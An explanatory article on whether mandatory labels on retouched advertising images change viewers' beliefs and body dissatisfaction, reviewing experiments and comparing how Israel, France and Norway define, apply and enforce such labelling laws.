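# Do legal labels on retouched images change what viewers believe and how they feel?

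## How a retouching label is meant to work

A retouching label is an advertiser's notice on a picture that the person in it has been digitally altered. Bury (2015) made several for experiments at Flinders University in Australia, reported in *Digital Alteration Disclaimer Labels on Fashion Magazine Advertisements*. She took fashion advertisements that each showed one very thin model, from magazines such as *Vogue* and *Marie Claire*, and put a small bordered box in a corner. One box read "Warning: This image has been digitally altered to lengthen and thin legs".

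Advertisers in Israel, France and Norway now have to do something similar by law. The Norwegian version is a standard mark with the words "retouched person advertisement", and the Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the rule, requires it to cover about 7% of the picture, normally in the upper left corner. The hope behind such laws is that a viewer who knows about the retouching will feel better about her own body, or at least no worse. That hope contains two separate claims: that the label changes what she believes about the picture, and that the new belief changes how she feels. Do both hold? ("She" is deliberate, since most of the research concerns girls and young women.)

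Retouching here means any digital change to a person's appearance, made while taking the picture or afterwards, such as a narrower waist, longer legs, smoother skin or a phone filter. Researchers usually call the notice a disclaimer, which gives a fact about the picture, whereas a warning label says that the picture, or trying to look like it, may harm the viewer. Bury's box opens with the word "Warning" but says only that the picture was altered, so in substance it is a disclaimer. Researchers use these terms loosely. Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues put "warning labels" in the title of a 2012 paper on what Bury describes as disclaimers, so anyone comparing experiments has to check what the participants read.

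### Can viewers see retouching for themselves?

A label would add little if viewers could spot retouching themselves. MacCallum and Widdows (2016), in *Altered Images*, describe an experiment in which participants looked at a photograph that had been airbrushed, for example to whiten teeth or remove spots and wrinkles. More than half did not notice the retouching, and many of those who did could not identify what had changed.

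That account rests on a 2015 conference paper. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) appears to be the full version of that work, and its overall results are slightly better. In the first experiment, 707 people each saw ten photographs, five of them altered, and recognised 60% of the altered ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 659 people saw new photographs and recognised 65% of the altered ones, but also wrongly suspected 42% of the untouched ones. These averages combine airbrushing with other changes, such as shadows that fall the wrong way and distorted bridges. People seldom both detected airbrushing and pointed to the right part of the picture.

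Detection is probably worse in everyday life, because the participants knew they were looking for fakes and typically spent about half a minute on each photograph, longer than most people look at a billboard. The airbrushing in these experiments was done only to faces, so they do not show whether a slimmed waist is easier or harder to spot.

In *Photoshop, fillers og falske glansbilder?*, a study for the Norwegian government, Steinnes, Teigen and Bugge (2019) found that teenagers were well aware that advertisers and influencers retouch their pictures. But this general knowledge is little help in judging a particular picture. MacCallum and Widdows report that it gave no help at all, but in the published experiments, people who believed that more than 70% of photographs are altered were slightly better at detecting the altered ones, though no better at finding the alteration. So a label gives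 viewers information they lack, that this particular picture has been retouched. It is less clear how useful that is to someone who already assumes that every advertisement is retouched.

### From the label to the viewer's feelings

The thin ideal is the cultural standard that treats a very slim body as the most attractive, and a woman internalises it when she adopts it as her own. Body dissatisfaction is the negative feeling she has when she sees a gap between her body and the body she wants. Psychologists study it both as a state (how she feels now) and as a trait (how she tends to feel over the years).

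Becker, Plasencia and colleagues (2014), in *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*, describe a widely used model in which internalising the thin ideal raises body dissatisfaction, which leads to dieting and low mood, which raise the risk of eating disorder symptoms. They caution that reducing a risk factor may or may not reduce the disorder, and this applies to labels too.

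The usual account is that magazine pictures affect how people feel about their own bodies through social comparison. Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people want to evaluate themselves and that, where no objective measure exists, they do it by comparing themselves with others. Looks have no objective measure. A woman who compares herself with a model is making an upward comparison, which is a comparison with someone who seems better off, and she usually feels worse afterwards. Festinger also thought that people prefer to compare themselves with similar people, and the case for labelling relies heavily on this. A body reshaped with software is not a relevant standard for a real one, so a viewer who knows about the software should stop making the comparison.

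Spelled out, the protective route has five links:

1. The advertiser applies the label.
2. The viewer notices it.
3. She judges the picture to be less realistic.
4. She compares herself with it less.
5. She feels less dissatisfied with her body than she would have without the label.

Experiments support the step from comparison to dissatisfaction. Bury asked some of her 378 participants to look at the advertisements, others to rate features such as layout, and others to rate statements that invited comparison, such as that the woman pictured was thinner than they were. The last group compared themselves most and ended up most dissatisfied, though agreeing with such a statement may be unpleasant in itself. Bury also cites a 2010 experiment by Tiggemann and Polivy in which women who compared themselves with models on intelligence, rather than looks, were less likely to feel worse about their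 bodies.

The assumption that disbelief reduces comparison looks much weaker, even before anyone tests a label. Fashion models already look very unlike the average woman, and women compare themselves with them anyway, perhaps because they take models to represent the norm they are supposed to meet. A label that reminds them of a further difference may therefore not stop the comparison. Comparison may also be automatic. On this view, which Bury takes from earlier work by Gilbert and by Want, a woman compares herself first and only afterwards considers whether the comparison was fair. She can then undo it only if she has enough attention and motivation.

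MacCallum and Widdows argue that for some women beauty is an ethical ideal, something they *ought* to strive for, and that people do not give up ethical ideals when they learn that nobody attains them. People still try to be humble, for example, even though nobody is perfectly humble. If this is right, a viewer can fully believe the label and still want the body in the picture.

A label can work only if the advertiser applies it and the viewer notices it. A laboratory study largely ensures both, because the researcher adds the label and keeps the viewer in front of the picture. Outside the laboratory, losses at the two steps multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that advertisers label half of the pictures they should and that half of the viewers notice. Then viewers notice a label in only a quarter of the cases where they should see one, and the average benefit is a quarter of that measured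 in the laboratory.

### Retouching less to avoid the label

A labelling rule could also protect people who never see a label. Advertisers who dislike the label can avoid it by retouching less, and viewers would then see fewer idealised bodies. The Norwegian Consumer Authority gives this as an aim of the rule, along with making consumers aware that the people in advertisements differ from reality.

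There is some sign that the French law, which took effect in October 2017, discouraged retouching. Mondaq's *Photo Retouching* reports that Getty Images, a large supplier of stock photographs, banned pictures with altered body shapes following the law. It also lists companies that cut back on retouching around that time for other reasons, including the American pharmacy chain CVS, which cited public health, so the law was at most one of several pressures.

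This deterrence route conflicts with the protective route, because viewers can learn only from labels that appear, whereas perfect deterrence would leave no labels at all. Zubi (2023), in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, looked for the Norwegian mark seven months after the rule took effect and found it on some brands' advertisements but not on influencers' feeds. She asked whether influencers were editing less or had become more discreet about it. Answering that requires finding out which pictures are retouched, not just counting labels.

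Deterrence also helps only if the replacement picture is better for the viewer. An advertiser who stops using slimming software but hires a thinner model avoids the label, and viewers see much the same image.

### Measuring a change in body dissatisfaction

Most experiments on labels roughly follow Bury's. The participant believes that she is taking part in a study of advertising. She marks how she feels right now on seven horizontal lines, each 100 millimetres long and running from "none" to "very much". Two of the lines concern dissatisfaction with her weight and with her appearance. The other five concern moods such as anxiety and anger, and are there to disguise the study's purpose. She then looks at fifteen advertisements for 45 seconds each, with or without labels depending on her group, and fills in the lines again. Her score, from 0 to 100, is the average position in millimetres of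 her marks on the two dissatisfaction lines.

The blank line has an advantage over a numbered scale because a participant can hardly remember exactly where she put her first mark, so she cannot simply repeat it. Its scores also correlate fairly well with those from a longer questionnaire on body dissatisfaction, at 0.66 for the weight line and 0.76 for the appearance line.

Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on the 100-millimetre line have a standard deviation of 25 millimetres and the labelled group averages 5 millimetres lower than the unlabelled one, *d* is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2, which by convention is a small effect.

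### Do idealised pictures cause the harm?

A label can be useful only if the picture does harm without it, and many experiments seem to show that it does. *#ForYou?*, a 2024 study of TikTok videos, summarises an older meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) by Groesz and colleagues, who found that body image was worse after people saw pictures of thin models than after they saw pictures of average-size models, plus-size models or objects.

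Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018) criticised this kind of evidence in *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, noting that 75 of the 80 studies in one meta-analysis had no control group or compared thin models with neutral images. Fashion models differ from neutral images in glamour and attractiveness as well as weight, so that comparison cannot show which of these caused the harm. The researchers took photographs of ten women of normal weight and digitally narrowed or widened the same bodies by about a sixth. They then randomly assigned women to view one set of pictures for about 15 minutes as part of a memory task. The first study had 90 women, and the second had 96 women with high body dissatisfaction. The averages below are for satisfaction with one's own size, from 0 to 10.

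| Bodies in the pictures | Study 1, before | Study 1, after | Study 2, before | Study 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | 5.60 | 5.77 | 3.72 | 3.81 |
| Unaltered | 4.77 | 5.65 | 3.85 | 4.32 |
| Widened | 5.48 | 5.96 | 4.20 | 5.25 |

In both studies, the groups differed by more than chance would easily explain, and body width was the cause, since nothing else varied between the pictures. In the second study, the narrowed and unaltered groups ended 0.51 points apart, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, which makes *d* about 0.32. The measurement beforehand matters because these groups had started 0.13 points apart, and subtracting that difference lowers *d* to about 0.24.

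The table also shows, less expectedly, that women who saw the narrowed bodies stayed about as satisfied as before, while the others became more satisfied. The thin pictures therefore did harm only in comparison with the pictures the others saw.

This may help to explain a pooled estimate that is otherwise hard to reconcile with the older ones. Hausenblas and colleagues limited their 2013 meta-analysis to experiments that took measurements before and after. According to *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, an article on a thinness trend in Chinese social media, they found that idealised pictures raised body dissatisfaction by a negligible amount overall (*d* = 0.03). The rise was 0.34 among people at risk of an eating disorder, while dissatisfaction fell very slightly in general samples.

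All of this concerns the minutes after exposure. The evidence for longer periods is of a weaker kind. *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image*, published in November 2025, followed women for four weeks. Those who had seen more thin-ideal pictures at the start had internalised the ideal more by the end, even after adjusting for how far they had internalised it to begin with. The pictures may have caused this, or women who were already moving towards the ideal may have sought the pictures out. The study cannot exclude the second explanation because it did not randomly assign women to see the pictures.

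Experiments have shown that body size in pictures has a short-term causal effect, but not that advertisements do lasting harm to the average viewer. A label can at best undo the damage a picture does, so if the average damage in a general sample is close to zero, even a perfect label would do almost nothing for that sample on average. Any benefit would have to go mainly to women who are already vulnerable.

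## Deciding which pictures must be labelled

A label can help only with the pictures that carry it, so a law's effect depends heavily on which pictures it covers. Israel passed the first such law in 2012, and it took effect on 1 January 2013. France's rule took effect in October 2017 and Norway's in July 2022. The Israeli law covers edits that make a body look smaller, the French one covers edits that make a figure slimmer or fuller, and the Norwegian one covers almost any digital change to a person's body or face.

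### The alteration that triggers the label

Israel requires a label on pictures that have been graphically edited "for the reduction of body measurements", according to *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight* (Gutreich, 2017), a report for the research centre of the Israeli parliament. That wording follows from the law's purpose, which was to limit the effect that exceptionally thin people in advertising have on body image and eating disorders. The definition does not cover editing that enlarges breasts or muscles or smooths skin.

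Article L2133-2 of the French public health code requires a label on commercial photographs of models when software has made the model's figure slimmer or fuller. Including fuller figures makes sense, because a retoucher can also hide protruding bones and make an underweight model look healthy. The French rule doesn't cover smaller changes, such as altered hair or removed blemishes, as Norway's Ministry of Children and Families noted in the bill for its own rule, Barne- og familiedepartementet's *Endringer i markedsføringsloven mv. (merking av retusjert reklame)* (2021).

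In 2023, France extended the labelling duty to faces and AI-generated people, but only for influencers, defined as people who promote things online for payment. Article 5 of law 2023-451, as passed, required them to add the words "Images retouchées" (retouched images) when someone had altered a figure or the appearance of a face, and "Images virtuelles" (virtual images) when artificial intelligence had produced the face or figure. The government amended the law by ordinance in November 2024 to fit EU rules, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

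In 2018 Norway's parliament, the Storting, asked the government for a label on advertisements in which retouching changes the shape of a body, an idea close to the French one. The ministry thought this too narrow, because software can make a person smaller all over without changing her shape. Its first draft, in December 2019, covered any change to the torso, arms or legs. It left out the head so that nobody would have to determine whether smooth facial skin came from software, make-up or Botox.

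Several organisations the ministry consulted wanted the rule to cover the face. The Consumer Authority pointed out that far more young people have minor facial treatments, such as lip injections, than major surgery on the body. The Norwegian Media Authority added that excluding the face would not make retouching easier to prove, since nobody can tell from a picture whether a slim arm is natural either. The Ombudsman for Children wanted the rule to cover filters used while taking the picture as well as later editing. The ministry conceded all these points. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 146* (2021) applies to any advertisement in which retouching "or other manipulation" has changed a body's shape, size or skin.

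The Norwegian Consumer Authority tells advertisers that they must label a picture even if the only change is to one pimple. It also says the label is compulsory whether or not the change makes the person more attractive, so adding wrinkles counts too. Advertisers therefore have to determine whether the person's appearance was changed, but don't have to judge whether the change might harm viewers.

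The clearer rule produces a vaguer label. A viewer who sees the Norwegian mark cannot tell whether the advertiser removed a pimple or reshaped the woman's waist, whereas an Israeli notice must say that editing made the body smaller. If the purpose is to stop a viewer comparing her body with one that does not exist, the Israeli notice is more useful.

### One advertisement under the three laws

Suppose a clothing brand photographs a young woman for an advertisement, then changes one thing in the picture or replaces her altogether. In the column on the influencer law, the brand also pays an influencer to post the picture.

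| What the brand does | Israel | France, 2017 rule | France, influencer law as passed in 2023 | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slims her waist with software | Label | Label | Label | Label |
| Removes one pimple with software | No label | No label | Arguable | Label |
| Enlarges her lips with software | No label | No label | Label | Label |
| Uses make-up and flattering light at the shoot | No label | No label | No label | No label |
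| Uses a wholly AI-generated model | Probably no label | Probably no label | "Virtual images" label | No label |

None of the laws requires a label for make-up or lighting. In Norway, lipstick that the model wears at the shoot needs no label, but the same colour added with software does, so two pictures can look identical and only one of them need a label. This distinction doesn't help viewers, but the ministry drew it because it thought that nobody could enforce a duty to label pictures of people who had used make-up, dieted or had cosmetic surgery.

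AI-generated models are the most awkward case. Kom24, a Norwegian news site about media and communication, reports the Consumer Authority's position that AI-generated people fall outside the labelling duty. The law's wording supports this because the duty concerns changes to a body, and an invented woman has no original body to change. By the same reasoning, an advertiser who uses AI to slim a real woman in a photograph should still need the label. Israel's law defines an advertisement as a photographed one, so it also seems to exclude AI-generated models.

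Perversely, a brand in Norway must label a picture of a real woman if it has removed a pimple, but it can show a synthetic woman with an impossible body without a label. An advertiser who wants to avoid the label can therefore replace the model with a synthetic one.

### Models who are thin without software

Israel and France both have separate rules that limit a brand's ability to avoid the label by hiring a thinner model instead of retouching. In Israel, anyone who appears in an advertisement must first provide a doctor's certificate that they are not underweight, based on an examination within the three months before the shoot. The minimum body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) for adults is 18.5, so a woman 1.75 metres tall must weigh at least about 57 kilograms. The law sets separate values for ages 13 to 17. France requires models to provide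 a medical certificate of good health and documentation of their body mass index.

The Norwegian bill contains nothing similar. The Ombudsman for Children warned that a label would pressure models to change their real bodies, for example through cosmetic surgery. The ministry accepted that models might diet more and have more surgery and injections. It called this unfortunate but did not think it a reason to drop the label.

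### Advertisements covered and people responsible

Israel's law covers photographed advertisements in print, electronic or other technological media that are intended for or accessible to the public. The French rule of 2017 is narrower, since it concerns photographs. Norway's ministry also had still pictures in mind at first, but it added films after all the organisations that commented on this point wanted them included. The Consumer Authority argued that films affect viewers at least as much as stills do, particularly on social media.

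Norway's labelling duty now covers many ordinary commercial materials. The Norwegian Consumer Authority says that product packaging, video thumbnails, stock images and invitations to customer events may need the mark. Staff portraits on a company's website are exempt unless the company uses them to sell something. Campaigns launched before 1 July 2022 are also exempt, but an old advertisement that returns after a break counts as new.

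All three countries regulate only advertising, so pictures that people retouch and share privately need no label. This excludes much of what teenagers look at. The Norwegian bill quotes researchers at the consumer research institute SIFO, who found that young people very commonly retouched pictures of themselves. The researchers thought that people who used filters heavily made comparison with polished images worse for themselves.

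In Israel, the advertising agent who produces an advertisement must include the notice, and the advertiser may not show the advertisement without it. Norway places the duty on the advertiser and on whoever designs the advertisement, including influencers who receive money or other benefits for a post. An influencer who promotes her own business counts as an advertiser.

The first Norwegian draft also made editors and others who pass on advertisements responsible for labelling them. The newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted and the Norwegian editors' association objected strongly. Amedia said that much of the advertising on Norwegian news sites comes through international exchanges, where software auctions the space within a millisecond while the page loads. The newspaper has no chance to check whether a picture is retouched. Amedia said these exchanges turn over 400 to 500 million kroner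 a year in Norway and help to pay for journalism. Schibsted added that its main competitors, Google and Facebook, would apparently escape the duty.

The ministry replaced the proposal with a weaker rule that editors must label or take down an unlabelled advertisement once they become aware of it. This is probably a sensible compromise for newspapers, but it leaves a gap in enforcement. The ministry assumed that foreign companies start most fashion and beauty campaigns and retouch the pictures before they reach Norway. Those companies must label advertisements aimed at Norwegian consumers, but Norwegian authorities have more trouble supervising them.

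### Wording, size and place

The Israeli law sets out what the notice must convey but not its exact words. The responsible minister may set the wording with a parliamentary committee's approval, but the committee told Gutreich in December 2016 that nobody had submitted such regulations. France requires the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph), and Norway has a standard mark.

Oslo already had its own label for advertising on municipal property. It warned that retouched advertising was harmful to health and could lead to low self-esteem and eating disorders, which makes it a warning label in the strict sense. The ministry rejected this text because it seemed to be aimed at whoever was responsible for the advertisement, not the people who would look at it. A group of teenagers who advised the Ombudsman for Children worried that a label with a word such as "fake" would also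 be a judgement on the body of the person in the picture.

The ministry published three draft marks in January 2022, two of which read "retouched person". In its consultation response, the Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet, 2022) preferred "retouched advertising". Influencers already have to identify their advertisements as advertising, and the authority feared that a second notice would distract from the first, especially in a clip of only a few seconds. The final mark combines the two wordings, so an influencer needs only one notice.

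Israel requires the notice to take up at least 7% of the advertisement, in a prominent place and in a clearly visible size and colour. Norway's ministry had proposed exactly 7%, and it was Forbrukertilsynet that asked for the present "about 7%", because advertisers would struggle to meet an exact figure without a tool that could handle every format. On a portrait-format social media post of 1080 by 1350 pixels, the calculation is:

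- whole picture: 1080 × 1350 = 1,458,000 pixels
- 7% of it: 0.07 × 1,458,000 = 102,060 pixels
- side of a square with that area: √102,060 ≈ 320 pixels

The mark would therefore be about 320 by 320 pixels and take up 30% of the picture's width. On a full A4 magazine page, it would be a 6.6-centimetre square. A mark that size is hard to overlook, and it also spoils the picture, which strengthens the deterrent. The French decree requires a notice that is easy to read and clearly distinct from the advertising message, but it sets no percentage, which leaves advertisers more freedom to keep the notice small.

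The Norwegian mark comes in a light and a dark version, and the advertiser must choose the one that contrasts better with the background. It goes below any username and moves out of its usual corner only if another compulsory label is already there. Forbrukertilsynet supported a fixed position because consumers would get used to it and notice the mark more easily.

The ministry considered letting advertisers show the mark for only six seconds in films shorter than 30 seconds. Forbrukertilsynet objected that many viewers miss the start of an advertisement and that some advertisers would make films just under the limit. The final rule requires the mark to stay on screen throughout the film, including when the retouched person is not in view.

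### Exemptions

Israel exempts advertisements that are not intended for the public in Israel. It also exempts non-commercial advertisements if the advertiser can show a distinct public interest in them.

In Norway the dispute was about small changes. The bill allowed the ministry to exempt retouching that does not add to the pressure to look a certain way, and in January 2022 the ministry proposed six exemptions: hair shape, eyelashes, lip colour, and the concealment of bruises, wounds and single pimples. Forbrukertilsynet supported all six and wanted to add tattoos, since removing a tattoo hardly promotes an unrealistic ideal. But it warned against a general exemption for pimples, because removing enough of them amounts to smoothing the whole skin.

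The regional youth council Ungdommens fylkesting Innlandet took the opposite view in *Høring* (2022). It argued that pimples and bruises are as natural as any other feature of skin, and that an exemption would continue the habit of removing whatever people dislike. The present guideline is in line with the council's view. It contains none of the six exemptions and lists most of these changes as examples that need the mark.

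Changes that need no label matter less for body image. Without a label, advertisers may change the colour of hair, teeth or eyes, remove crumbs from a face, and adjust brightness or contrast, as long as the adjustment does not in effect alter the body. They may also distort a body as an obvious joke.

The strict version risks label fatigue, a problem the ministry itself had described. If nearly every advertisement carries the mark, people may stop noticing it. The youth council wanted ordinary skin to look normal, and the ministry wanted the mark to stay noticeable. A rule without exemptions for minor edits can achieve both only if most advertisers respond by no longer retouching small blemishes such as pimples.

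### Sanctions and proof

The Israeli law has no sanctions. The bill originally contained fines, and a later version replaced them with provision for class actions, but the parliament passed the law with neither. Enforcement therefore depends on someone choosing to sue for breach of statutory duty or seek a court order, or on a public body, such as the broadcasting regulator, requiring its advertisers to follow the law.

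In France the fine is €37,500 or 30% of what the advertisement cost to produce. A percentage makes sense because a large fashion house could treat a fixed fine as part of the budget.

Norway's ministry at first wanted only coercive fines, which an advertiser pays if it ignores an order to add the mark or withdraw the advertisement. Under that plan, an advertiser could break the rule without being fined until the authority found out. The Consumer Authority and others asked for penalties for past breaches as well, and the ministry agreed. These penalties apply only to breaches that are intentional or negligent, and also serious or repeated.

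Proving that a picture has been retouched is the harder problem. The Norwegian Media Authority thought it pointless to try to prove this by looking at the picture, and both Israel and Norway rely on the original file instead. Israeli agencies must keep their original photographs until the time limit for legal claims has passed. In Norway, the advertiser has to show that a suspicious picture has not been retouched, and the Norwegian Consumer Authority recommends keeping all original files for this purpose. However, the authority needs clear evidence of a past breach to impose a penalty for it.

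The Consumer Authority also told the ministry that it would not normally prioritise cases about minor changes. The duty to label applies even if an advertiser removes only a single pimple, but that advertiser has little reason to expect a case.

### Norway's reasons for a label, and the objections

The ministry said it did not know what effect labelling has. It assumed that people who knew a body had been manipulated would be less keen to look like it, and that attitudes would change over time. The research section of the bill relies on surveys and interviews with young Norwegians, many of whom wanted labels. It cites no experiments that tested labels, although Bury had reported hers six years earlier.

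The ministry had better evidence for deterrence. Oslo had required labels on retouched pictures in its contracts for advertising on bus shelters, city bikes and the underground, and advertisers there had almost entirely stopped using retouched pictures. However, Oslo could refuse to renew the contract of a company that did not comply, and a national regulator has no such power over advertisers. Oslo's rule also applied only to bodies, and advertisers could still retouch faces and use thin models.

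The other main argument was that voluntary rules had failed. In Australia, the head of the advisory group behind a voluntary code on body image later said the code had been unsuccessful and called for legislation. The ministry also doubted that teaching people about advertising had noticeably reduced the pressure. None of the organisations it consulted opposed the labelling duty itself.

The ministry listed several arguments against the label. Advertisers might choose models closer to the ideal, label fatigue might set in, and some foreign companies might stop advertising in Norway, which would cost newspapers and municipalities income. The ministry judged the arguments in favour to be stronger, but it could not quantify either side.

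The main legal objection concerned proportionality. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). A duty to label advertisements restricts trade in services, so the state must show that the duty serves a legitimate aim, is suited to achieving it and goes no further than necessary. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows EEA rules, found the ministry's first assessment too general. It pointed out that a measure must at least be reasonably effective, and suggested that labelling only advertisements aimed at children and young people might be enough.

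It also asked whether the real aim was to protect consumers' economic interests. EU law on unfair commercial practices does not let countries set stricter rules for that purpose. The ministry answered that the aim was better health, which falls outside that restriction. The ministry rejected a rule limited to young people because young people also see advertisements meant for adults, and because advertisers and officials would have to decide who the audience was for each advertisement.

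That answer addresses necessity reasonably well, but not suitability. The ministry said the duty was suited to protecting public health but conceded that its precise effect was unknown. If labels do not make viewers feel better, the legal case must depend mainly on deterrence.

The ministry had less difficulty with free expression, which it considered when assessing a stronger measure, a ban on advertisements that show unrealistic or unhealthy ideals of beauty. Norway's constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than speech on matters of public interest, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions necessary to protect health. The ministry concluded that neither the constitution nor the convention would prevent such a ban. It rejected the ban because nobody could define an unrealistic ideal precisely enough to enforce the ban. A label restricts advertisers less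 because they may still publish the picture, although they must attach a message they would not choose.

### Proposals in Denmark and Britain

In October 2022, Denmark's government proposed a labelling scheme for retouched advertising pictures and films. The proposal was part of a bill from Erhvervsministeriet, the business ministry, that also dealt with the sale of nitrous oxide, *Lov om ændring af lov om salg og markedsføring af lattergas* (2022). The government reintroduced the scheme in March 2023, and Folketinget's *Lovforslag nr. L 26*, from the 2024–25 session, revived part of it with a planned start on 1 July 2025. It is unclear whether parliament passed that version. One trade association objected that relabelling packaging would cost its industry more than 4 million kroner a year and that health could not justify this. Erhvervsministeriet replied that unrealistic pictures can damage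 young people's self-esteem and that a label would make the retouching visible. The business organisation Dansk Erhverv pointed out that digital advertising sent from another EU country usually has to follow only that country's law, and that many of the influencers Danes follow post from abroad.

In Britain, the Conservative MP Luke Evans introduced bills in 2020 and 2022 to make advertisers label digitally altered bodies, but neither became law. Britain also has no specific rule for AI-generated people. *Beauty brands* (2026), by the law firm Lee and Thompson, advises companies that they have no automatic duty to disclose that an influencer is AI-generated, but that failing to do so may count as misleading advertising.

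## Getting advertisers to apply the label

An advertisement without a label is hard to interpret. The advertiser may have left the person's body alone, made a change that the law does not cover, or broken the law, and viewers cannot tell which. Counting labels does not settle the matter, because the share of advertisements that carry one depends on two unknown numbers:

share with a label = share that need a label × compliance rate

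The compliance rate is the share of pictures needing a label that have one. It can't be calculated from the share of all advertisements that have a label without also knowing how many needed one. If 2% of a country's advertisements have a label, advertisers there may retouch only 2% of their pictures and label all of them, or they may retouch 40% and label one in twenty. The law works very well in the first case and hardly works in the second.

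### What an enforcer needs

The finished advertisement isn't enough to establish whether an unlabelled image was retouched. That requires a public body to check, access to the original files, and a rule about who has to prove what. Sanctions and inspections matter too, since an advertiser who expects neither risks little by leaving the label off.

An original file is the best evidence of retouching because an inspector can compare it with the published picture instead of guessing. But the original isn't always available. Norway's rule also covers filters applied while taking a picture, and if the app saves only the filtered version, no original exists. When a foreign company retouches a campaign before sending it to Norway, the local advertiser may never have had the original. The Norwegian Consumer Authority still holds that advertiser responsible for working out whether the picture needs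 a label.

In Norway, the burden of proof falls on the advertiser, but only once the authority has a reason for suspicion, and skilful retouching gives it none. In the detection experiments, even people who knew they were looking for fakes missed many of them. An authority that acts only on suspicion will probably catch mostly clumsy editing.

Random checks avoid this problem and can be small. Suppose an authority asks for the originals of 100 randomly chosen unlabelled advertisements and finds that none needed a label. If 3% of all unlabelled advertisements broke the rule, this result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the authority could be fairly confident that the true share was below 3%.

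Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, already checks companies' documents in other markets. According to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, it asked eight companies connected with "buy now, pay later" services for information and examined their documentation in December 2025. The authority would learn far more from a similar request to fashion and beauty advertisers than from counting labels.

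### Israel: a law without an enforcer

In June 2017, four and a half years after the Israeli law took effect, no ministry accepted responsibility for enforcing it. Gutreich traced how this happened. Earlier bills had given the task to the Ministry of Health. Rachel Adato, the member of parliament who sponsored the law, argued that it mainly concerned employment, and the health ministry agreed. Parliament therefore made the Minister of Industry, Trade and Employment responsible.

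That ministry later became the Ministry of Economy and Industry, and in July 2016 the government moved its employment work to the welfare ministry. The government also transferred a list of laws, but the retouching law was not on it. When Gutreich asked who was in charge, the welfare ministry pointed to the economy ministry. The economy ministry replied that it had appointed nobody and had lost its enforcement unit in the reorganisation. It added that a law meant to prevent illness belonged with another ministry, which it did not name. The health ministry considered enforcement a commercial matter and suggested that the economy ministry send experts on surprise visits to fashion shoots.

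The reorganisation explains only part of the lack of enforcement. As Gutreich pointed out, the economy ministry still had its enforcement unit for the law's first three and a half years but did not assign it to enforce the law. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, had called for closer supervision in a report for 2012.

Gutreich collected other people's observations of advertisements and did no survey of her own. Students at a law clinic in Herzliya had looked through the websites and catalogues of dozens of Israeli and foreign companies that import clothes and advertise in Israel. They found only one notice about slimming edits, in small letters at the bottom of a website, and it did not meet the law's requirements.

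Two newspaper groups also reported few or no notices. The Yediot Aharonot group found none in a sample of its publications, and its advertising staff remembered none from the previous year. The head of the Jerusalem Post group said that such notices were rare. The group's digital managers remembered no notices and no models with unnatural-looking proportions. They had therefore not questioned any advertisers, although well-made retouching does not look unnatural. A third publisher, Israel Hayom, had no data.

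None of these people compared advertisements with the original files, so the companies might have stopped retouching models to look thinner. Evidence about the law's other duty, to obtain medical certificates for models, makes this less likely. That duty applies whether or not anyone retouches the picture, so a missing certificate is much clearer evidence of a breach than a missing label. The head of Yuli, a large modelling agency, told Gutreich that clients had asked for certificates when the law was new but that almost none still did. One of Israel's health funds asked its medical directors and family doctors, and none remembered a request for a certificate. If companies ignored the duty that applied to all their advertisements, they probably did not take much more care over the label.

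Broadcasting was the exception, because it had a regulator willing to act. Two days before the law took effect, the Second Authority for Television and Radio told broadcasters that they had to enforce it. The authority later received 11 complaints about seven advertisements. It checked either the models' medical certificates or whether the images had been edited to make the models look slimmer, and found all seven advertisements lawful. This is encouraging, but seven is very few, and some of the complaints may have concerned only a model's weight. Gutreich could not establish how the authority made these checks.

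The economy ministry had received no complaints, and the courts could not say how many lawsuits people had brought under the law. The chairman of the Israeli Association of Eating Disorders thought there might be some informal enforcement, since people sometimes warned municipalities about posters of extremely thin models and got the posters removed. Such removals may reduce the number of very thin models on display, but they don't get advertisers to label retouched images.

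In March 2016, Nurit Koren and 42 other members of parliament proposed a bill to strengthen the law, which they called a "dead letter". The bill had several parts:

- Offenders would pay fines, and the money would go to a fund for preventing and treating eating disorders.
- Prosecutors could charge office holders in the organisations responsible.
- People harmed by a breach could seek compensation.
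- The economy ministry would publish offenders' details on its website for 12 months.
- Public bodies could not take part in advertising that broke the law.

Being publicly named for a breach might worry a fashion brand more than a modest fine would. But Gutreich noticed that the bill did not specify which ministry would supervise the law. Without a supervisor, someone outside government would still have to discover the breach, and outsiders do not have the original image files.

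### Norway: much guidance and few inspections

Norway avoided Israel's first mistake by giving one regulator, the Consumer Authority, the power to penalize advertisers and others who contribute to a breach, including managing directors and board members. Companies can appeal to the Market Council, a separate body.

The authority began with guidance. Forbrukertilsynet's *Årsrapport 2022* describes a written guide, an online tool for adding the mark, an information video, lectures and a webinar. The mark was also available as a filter or sticker on several social media platforms. Because the rule was only six months old, the authority sensibly made its main aim that year to explain the rule and get advertisers to use the mark correctly. It also raised some individual cases after tips or because it suspected retouching.

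Inspections did not follow on any scale. Kom24 reports that the authority carried out only two in just over three years and that nobody received a penalty. The authority was active elsewhere in that period, as its annual reports show:

| Year | Cases raised with businesses, all subjects | Decisions involving fines, announced or made, all subjects | Reported work on the retouching label |
|---|---|---|---|
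| 2022 | 120 | 14 | Guidance, labelling tool, some individual cases |
| 2023 | 382 | 25 | Detection tools to be explored, legal assessment of AI-generated people |
| 2025 | 170 | 11 | None in the chapter on supervision |

One reason is that the authority had other priorities. The ministry had asked it to pay particular attention to the new retouching rule in 2022. According to Forbrukertilsynet's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024), the ministry's list for 2023 included marketing to children and the electricity market but did not single out retouching. The electricity market took up more of the authority's supervision work that year than any other subject. The supervision department had 37 employees. In the report for 2025, the authority's director, Bente Øverli, wrote that limited resources kept it from taking up as many cases as it would like.

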